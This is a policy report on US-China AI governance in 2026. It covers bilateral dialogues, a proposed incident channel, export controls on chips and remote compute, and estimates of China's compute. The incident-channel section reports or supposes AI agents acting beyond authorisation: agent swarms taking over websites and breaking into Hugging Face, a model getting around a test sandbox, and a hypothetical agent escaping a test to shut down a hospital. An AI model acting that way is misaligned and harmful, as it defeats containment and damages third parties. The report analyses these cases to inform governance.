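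The United Nations would give a voice to the many countries that build no frontier models but would suffer from a disaster. It would also suit Beijing, which has more support there than it would in a group of democratic AI powers. But Amodei feared that agents might become able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and nearly 200 governments are unlikely to agree on binding limits in that time. Beijing also accepts talks outside the UN. After the September summit, Guo called the new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while repeating that the UN should have the central role.

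### Could Beijing make its companies slow down?

The best evidence that the Chinese government could slow AI companies down comes from 2023. Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules for generative AI, and released several major products once the rules were in force. Baidu, for example, presented its Ernie Bot in March but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, five and a half months later. That delay was longer than any American pause in 2026 whose length is known.

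But the government was delaying services offered to the public, which are easy to see and block. The companies could keep training and improving their models while they waited. A pause in frontier development would have to restrict what companies do inside their data centres, and would harm them much more. In 2023, officials were also worried mainly about what chatbots might say, a subject on which the Chinese state has long experience and firm views. They have not yet shown that they would accept a similar delay over the risk of a cyberattack or a pathogen.

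The government also wants companies to use AI much more. In August 2025 the State Council issued a plan called "AI+" to promote AI throughout society, according to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance. The plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of intelligent devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A strict standard for agents would slow this adoption, so officials under pressure to meet the targets may prefer a standard that most products already pass.

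A limit on the most capable models might conflict less with this plan. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that the country's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model". He expects factories and the companies that equip them to gain the most from AI, Asia Times reported. Factories can get much of that benefit from existing models. If China's leaders agree, they could accept slower frontier development at a lower economic cost than talk of a race suggests.

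They may not agree, because a country that only applies AI remains dependent on whoever builds the best models. China's leaders have also pressed for self-sufficiency in every part of the industry, including models. The CAC can probably stop a Chinese company from releasing a product, but nobody has seen Beijing tell a leading developer to stop building one because it might be too dangerous.

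## What have the two governments agreed so far?

By late November 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and to keep people involved in certain military decisions. They had not agreed on any limit to what developers may build or how fast. Each government's account of the September summit has only three sentences on the dialogue and the channel.

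### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, including chip controls. But both sides described the talks as constructive and wanted to continue them.

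The delegations seem to have come for different purposes. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation and sent officials who worked on technology and security. China's Foreign Ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, while the Americans wanted to discuss particular risks.

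The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalists ran the talks without backing from an institution with technical skill and authority over frontier models. That may have contributed, but technical staff might not have saved the talks. The new administration cared more about chip controls, and expertise did little to protect officials from removal. In April 2026, the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI four days after he started.

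Joe Biden and Xi reached one understanding when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced afterwards that both had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". The two countries' leaders had never formally said this before. The commitment is narrow, and neither side can check that the other is keeping it. A military could honour it and still use AI to detect incoming missiles and recommend a response. An officer with a few minutes to decide might then do little more than approve the recommendation.

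### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" between the two countries. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry said the leaders had also agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, but Asia Society notes that Washington did not issue a matching statement.

Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to impose them while competing. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) also describes misuse by terrorists and criminals as a worry the two governments share. Preventing such misuse is an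 easy aim to endorse because neither government has to restrain itself, but it conflicts with releasing powerful open-weight models.

CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) expected the Beijing summit to be the first of four meetings between Trump and Xi that year, so officials had a series of deadlines. Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that by early September they were planning separate AI talks for the middle of the month. The US wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested asking developers in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. It also planned to complain about distillation, and worried that a future Chinese model might be as good at hacking as Mythos.

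Chinese officials repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks and wanted them to be a major result of the coming summit. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Chen quotes, said they were also concerned about whether the US regulated its most advanced models enough. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators claimed Washington was the side that needed the talks, because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage.

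The New York meeting on 20 September was mainly about trade. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but gives it only one sentence, at the end. Berkowitz reports that Bessent used the weekend's meetings to work on the incident channel. A few days later both governments announced a date for the "next" exchange on AI, so they apparently counted the September talks as part of the dialogue.

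### The Washington summit, 23 to 25 September

The two governments published separate accounts of Xi's state visit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the site ChinaTechNews, also quotes the English text from China's State Council:

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
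|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on SI's risks and benefits | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The two governments' wording is so similar that officials probably negotiated it together. The American date allows for an earlier meeting, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gives November itself. This made no practical difference because both governments expected to meet in Shenzhen that month.

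The difference in names comes from Trump, who thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the Chinese text kept the older term. The mismatch is harmless in a short announcement, but a more detailed agreement would have to define which systems it covers, because researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people.

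Neither text limits AI development or mentions checks on compliance. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more cautious in public and said that AI should always remain under human control.

The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to a Chinese statement that gave few details, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter if an AI system caused a military incident, but the governments announced it separately from the AI channel and have not explained how the two would work together.

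### Shenzhen, 19 November

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. He said the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The result he announced ten days later was about military use.

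Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said the same day that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Trump had earlier told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" that would not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

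Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, because Xinhua was reporting Xi's words rather than an agreement between the two men, and the quoted remark doesn't mention the military.

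No joint text appears to be public, so the details of the military commitment come from Bessent's interview, in which he described it in two ways. He said people must take part in "any" military decision, which would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself. He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, which supports a narrower reading that would let a commander order an attack and leave the individual strikes to machines. The US military would probably prefer the narrower reading, since its leadership announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to Frudd.

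Even the narrow version is broader than the Lima statement, because it covers conventional forces as well as nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since a person who presses a button to approve a machine's plan is involved even if he has no time to read it.

After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, VOA reported. The military understanding suggests that slightly more was possible. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met, but this did not prevent the understanding.

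It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself took place in November. The leaders discussed AI, but the accounts from Bessent, Trump and Xinhua do not mention a separate meeting of officials or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected.

Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government appears to have published plans for AI there. Trade may well take up most of their time, because the two-month extension of their trade truce expires around 10 January.

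### How would an incident channel work?

Suppose an American developer's agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the attack to servers in California. They could reasonably suspect the US government and might recommend retaliation. US officials could send a quick message to explain that it was an accident and help the hospital stop the agent, but several things would have to happen before that message arrived.

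First, the developer would have to notice the problem and tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already requires companies to report cybersecurity incidents, but mainly those that have done enough harm. The US framework for frontier models, which Trump created by executive order in June 2026, is voluntary. Asia Society explains that it encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, mainly to test its hacking abilities.

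New reporting duties may be hard to introduce. Chen reports that in early September both countries signed the Carolina Principles, an agreement among G20 members that discourages rules specifically for AI. A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. In the spring of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, but the public learned of this only in September.

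The governments would then need a threshold for telling each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The choice would make a large difference:

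| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Doubtful |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website | Only if its servers are in the US or China | Probably not |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 gets around a British test sandbox | No | No |
| An agent shuts down a Shanghai hospital | Yes | Yes |

If the threshold for a warning were serious harm, most warnings would come after the damage. A lower threshold could give earlier notice of what a new kind of agent can do, but every notice would also reveal something about a country's best models to a rival. Both governments may therefore prefer the higher threshold, at least at first.

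Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel should work better for accidents. A government could ask for help tracing criminals who had used the other country's model, but it would be unlikely to report an attack it had ordered.

Someone must also be available to send and receive the message. Triolo expects each country to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in an existing safety institution or a new regulator. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so news of an incident during one country's working day would usually reach the other at night. The staff would need to understand what the developer told them and have permission to pass it on without waiting for several departments to agree.

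Deciding what the message should say is harder. To stop the agent, the hospital would need to know how it got in, which accounts it was using and whether its developer had shut it down. But the agent may have entered through a software flaw that also exists in thousands of American systems. If Washington described the flaw, it would help the hospital but also give Chinese intelligence a way into those systems. Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

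Finally, the government that received the warning would have to decide whether to believe it, since a country that had attacked deliberately could also claim an accident. It might ask for the agent's logs before ruling out an attack. It would also need a way to alert hospitals or power companies without causing panic. Sisson said communication should quickly reach the two leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

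The governments have publicly settled almost none of this. Berkowitz reported in September that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders have agreed that a channel should exist, but there is no public evidence that it is usable yet.

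### Who speaks for each side?

Bessent leads for the US, largely because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations he was already running. His usual Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, is also responsible for finance and trade. One of Chen's sources said Beijing might instead consider Ding Xuexiang, a more senior vice premier who coordinates policy on technology and AI. Ding's appointment would suggest that Beijing wanted more from the dialogue than stable relations.

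Bessent and He are better matched than the delegations in Geneva were, and both have authority from their leaders. But neither is an expert on frontier models, and Asia Society points out that Bessent has only a small staff to coordinate the many American agencies involved. It calls the general problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know most about testing models usually have little power, and the powerful agencies usually lack that knowledge.

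CAISI has most of the US government's expertise in testing frontier models, but it cannot stop a release and its agreements with developers are voluntary. The Energy Department has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so the department would be useful if the talks covered weapons.

In China, the CAC can block a product, but no single agency has both the skill to evaluate frontier risks and authority over all the ministries involved. The Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outside experts. Some institutions that do test models would be awkward partners because of their legal status, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the US Entity List.

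If Bessent and He agreed to exchange methods for testing whether a model can hack, CAISI would know which methods were worth sharing, but the National Security Agency might object that some of them reveal American capabilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could explain its own tests but could not promise that DeepSeek would use them. Trade officials could therefore announce the exchange but not carry it out alone, and the scientists who could design it would need others to approve it.

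A shortage of technical staff also makes misunderstandings more likely. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess its safety, and people in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology. An engineer would ask whether the researchers wanted the model's weights, which would be a serious concession, or only an account to query it.

Leaving AI with trade negotiators has another disadvantage. They are used to exchanging a concession on one subject for a concession on another. If the warning channel's future depends on tariffs or coal purchases, it could close when relations are bad, which is when the two governments most need it.

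### Unofficial talks

Experts from both countries also meet without formal authority to negotiate. Diplomats call such meetings Track II when the participants are private individuals, and Track 1.5 when officials join them. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track II dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals before the September talks, according to Chen. In late August, experts and officials discussed AI guardrails at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing attended by the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd.

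The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. They issued joint statements after meetings near Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua University, signed statements calling for red lines that AI should not cross. Their signatures do not bind the Chinese government, but Asia Society thinks people like them are the most likely source of the technical expertise and trust an official channel would need. American officials, including those at CAISI, had not yet engaged seriously with them.

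## What do American export controls restrict?

American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips and many of the parts and machines they would need to make equally good ones. Since 19 November 2026, the controls have also limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent in other countries. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes the rules, can still license any sale. In 2026 it became more willing to license some chips but tightened the rules on renting.

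| What the US restricts | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Sales to China need a licence; BIS considers Nvidia's H200 case by case and largely refuses better chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Sales to China need a licence |
| Chip-making machines | Sales of advanced machines to China need a licence |
| Companies on the Entity List | They need a licence for controlled American goods |
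| Remote access | Data centres need a licence to rent Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power |
| AI models | No general licensing rule, but the government restricted two models in June 2026 |

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS ranks chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so its score is the same either way.

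Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H200 has the same processor with more memory, so its TPP is the same. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, can do 148 trillion, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the current thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023). A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and the H100 and H200 have more than three times that. A lower tier, in which the seller must at least notify BIS, starts at 2,400. The H20's TPP is about 1 per cent below that threshold.

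A designer could try to avoid these limits by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones, so BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. In the lower tier, the TPP threshold drops to 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20's density is about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), so this test doesn't restrict it either.

TPP does not count memory. When a model answers users, its speed often depends more on how fast the chip can read data from memory than on how fast it can calculate. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second, more than the standard H100, so it is good for running models even though it is weak for training. This became a problem for BIS in 2025.

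### Memory, machines and listed companies

BIS restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. AI processors need this memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Huawei can design its own processors, but the leading makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean and American.

American export controls also restrict the machines China would need to make its own advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tightened these limits. The US cannot restrict this equipment alone, because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. The Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls on chipmaking equipment.

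Few of the restricted chips come from American factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's best ones. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rules, which can require an American licence for goods made abroad if their makers used American technology. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended these rules as part of the same set of changes that restricted memory.

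BIS uses the Entity List to apply this authority to particular companies. In October 2023, it added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a licence to supply them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. So a Chinese company can lose its Taiwanese manufacturer even if it has bought nothing from the US.

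A company on the list can try to avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that is not on it. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the list. It suspended this change in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, with the suspension set to end on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The later extension of the truce does not by itself prolong the suspension.

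### From the first rule to the H200

The first broad chip rule, in October 2022, covered chips that had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. A year later, BIS dropped the link condition, which restricted both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new rule. These redesigns were predictable, because designers can see from a fixed threshold exactly what they can still sell.

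In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for some buyers and destinations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as giving access to those who would accept security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration announced shortly before that date that it would not enforce it.

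A lesser-known rule from the same month survived. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and chip packagers to vet their customers more carefully. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the designer has a trusted status or the manufacturer can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips through a front company that claims to want something harmless.

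The administration then reversed its policy on the H20 twice. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence because of its memory and connection speeds, even though its TPP was below the threshold. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give Washington 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. These reversals are hard to explain on security grounds, because a share of the revenue did not make the chip any safer to sell.

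The H200 policy went further, because the H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for case-by-case review of H200 sales, including that the chip must be on sale in the United States. Baker McKenzie adds that exporters must certify that there is enough supply for American buyers, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and check customers and remote users. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) also lists a 25 per cent tariff and a 50 per cent cap on volume.

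The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Compute Law Blog. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, so BIS may have chosen the limit to include it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify. Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

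### Chinese companies in other countries

Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations. When the administration stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS gave no clear answer for a year, then said on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had been in force all along.

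The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime does not seem to be public, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* calls it unclear. Under the statement, data centres that otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

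Most people thought the controls still let Chinese companies rent chips they did not own. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand moved from China to its neighbours as the American rules became stricter.

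### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule that restricts remote access to advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026. BIS put it into effect three days later without waiting for public comments. The rule has two separate licence requirements, one based on the customer and one on the country.

The first applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

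Dividing 12 million by the H100's score gives about 760 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they would take just over five months to do the 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3.2. They would take about nine years to do the 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run in the earlier example, which 10,000 chips could finish in 100 days. The threshold therefore allows useful work but not a large frontier training run.

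The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work as a single system. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. These chips would be of little use for one large training run, because chips in such a run must exchange data constantly, but the company could use them to serve customers or run many small experiments.

The rule also applies to chips already in place. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully bought 5,000 H200s for local customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The chips would not move, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer, so the company would need a licence. It would also need one if it rented the chips to a Singaporean company that was training a model for the Chinese developer.

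Data centres that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and says that an application alone is not enough. BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose or make clear whether operators must add together the computing power they rent to unrelated Chinese customers.

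Suppliers have to ask data centres how they check their customers, including who owns or controls them. If a data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Suppliers therefore cannot excuse a sale by saying they did not ask, though a customer can still lie.

The main exemption from the data-centre requirement is for systems that only rank, filter or suggest products or content. ByteDance could rent thousands of chips to choose videos for TikTok users, provided the supplier reported it, but not to train a chatbot. The same chips can do both jobs, so somebody has to check how they are being used. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exemption for data centres run by American companies.

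The second requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS thinks buyers there are too likely to pass the chips on to China. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for certain approved companies. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

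BIS also made it harder for chip designers without trusted status to have advanced chips made abroad. The effects extend well beyond China, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some Israeli designers. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced.

### Can BIS regulate a rental?

BIS used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale quotes this guidance and argues that the new rule creates a large exception to it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote use. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, but it has not become law.

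The rule also says that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. The older rule covered chips sent abroad "for" a Chinese company, and BIS interprets this as having always included cases where a Chinese company rented more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's statements about past deals contestable.

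I think the critics are right about the past, because BIS would have had little reason to ask Congress for this power if it believed it already had it, and companies could reasonably rely on its published guidance. The case for the new data-centre rule is better because it starts from the chips, which BIS clearly can regulate when they leave the US. But a court might still reject parts of the rule, and a supplier planning a data centre for the next ten years has to allow for that.

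Congress could settle the question by passing the bill. If it does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Export controls may not weaken under Democratic majorities. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

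An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chip companies offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version two months later. Both bills had wide support but neither became law, so the president and his departments still mostly decide the controls and can reverse them as quickly as they did with the H20.

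### Access to AI models

The US has tried to control models as well as chips. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. The rule did not cover open-weight models. The November 2026 rule removed the control on weights.

Foreign customers can use a closed model remotely without having its weights. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricted foreign access on the grounds that remote use can count as a release of controlled technology. The order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

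The suspension is over, and the changes that Holland & Knight list in the November rule include no new control on models. But the department could still use the reasoning behind the June order. If remote use counts as an export, it can restrict the next model by letter, without first publishing a rule specifying which capabilities would require a licence. This lets it act quickly in an emergency, but developers and their foreign customers can't know in advance what it will restrict.

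American developers' terms of service usually restrict Chinese users more than the law does. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they are based. Anthropic says Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts for distillation, which suggests that such terms are hard to enforce.

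### How has China responded?

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals that other countries' factories need. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US in December 2024, a day after the US restricted high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025 it added licence requirements for several rare earths. That October it announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the US regulates some goods made abroad.

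The threat worked, at least temporarily. In the truce that followed, China suspended the October controls and the ban on the three minerals, and the US suspended its extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries. China's suspension of the mineral ban was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that reimposing the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce, so Beijing had reason to wait.

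Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to license the H20, the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid it. In September, another regulator found that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law. When the US opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, Chinese customs officers reportedly blocked the chip at first, before the government approved some purchases by large companies.

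Beijing complains about a ban on chips while telling companies not to buy them. This is consistent if it wants Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to have customers at home, and its AI developers to be able to rent the best chips abroad. The November rule threatens their ability to rent those chips.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS announced the rule. It said the US had interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion". But Beijing had not retaliated by the time the leaders met in Shenzhen two days later. The Chinese account of the summit did not mention chips, and the two governments agreed there to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations.

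## Have the controls slowed Chinese frontier AI?

American export controls have almost certainly left Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have. It is much harder to say whether this has put their models further behind, because nobody can observe how those models would have developed without the controls.

The controls have changed over time and been enforced unevenly. For a year after October 2022, Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100. They could buy the weaker H20 until April 2025, and they rented better chips abroad until November 2026. Hindustan Times reports that American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but the Commerce Department was still reluctant to call it a security threat two years later. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Washington held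 off blacklisting DeepSeek and CXMT, China's largest memory-chip maker, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If Chinese AI did well in these years, the reason may be that controls don't work or that the US didn't apply them properly.

Each kind of evidence has its limits. Chip counts show roughly how much compute China has, but not how much it would have had without the controls. Developers know what holds them back, but they may exaggerate a shortage or hide where their chips come from. The lag in capability matters most for the race argument, but it also depends on talent, money and distillation.

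### How much compute does China have?

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used data that mostly run to the end of 2025:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
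| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the compute needed to train and run China's models, and got almost the same answer. The agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that it could be luck.

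Other estimates are lower because they leave more out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and Chinese production to estimate that, since 2022, about 10 per cent of AI compute has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the US. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total would be 9 per cent, so the estimates are closer than they first appear.

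The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk started with known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for those nobody has found. It doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. But that delay matters little, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. A developer in Beijing can send the training data in advance and collect the model at the end. If rented chips can be used for large training runs, renting weakened the controls more than ChinaTalk suggests.

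### Smuggled chips

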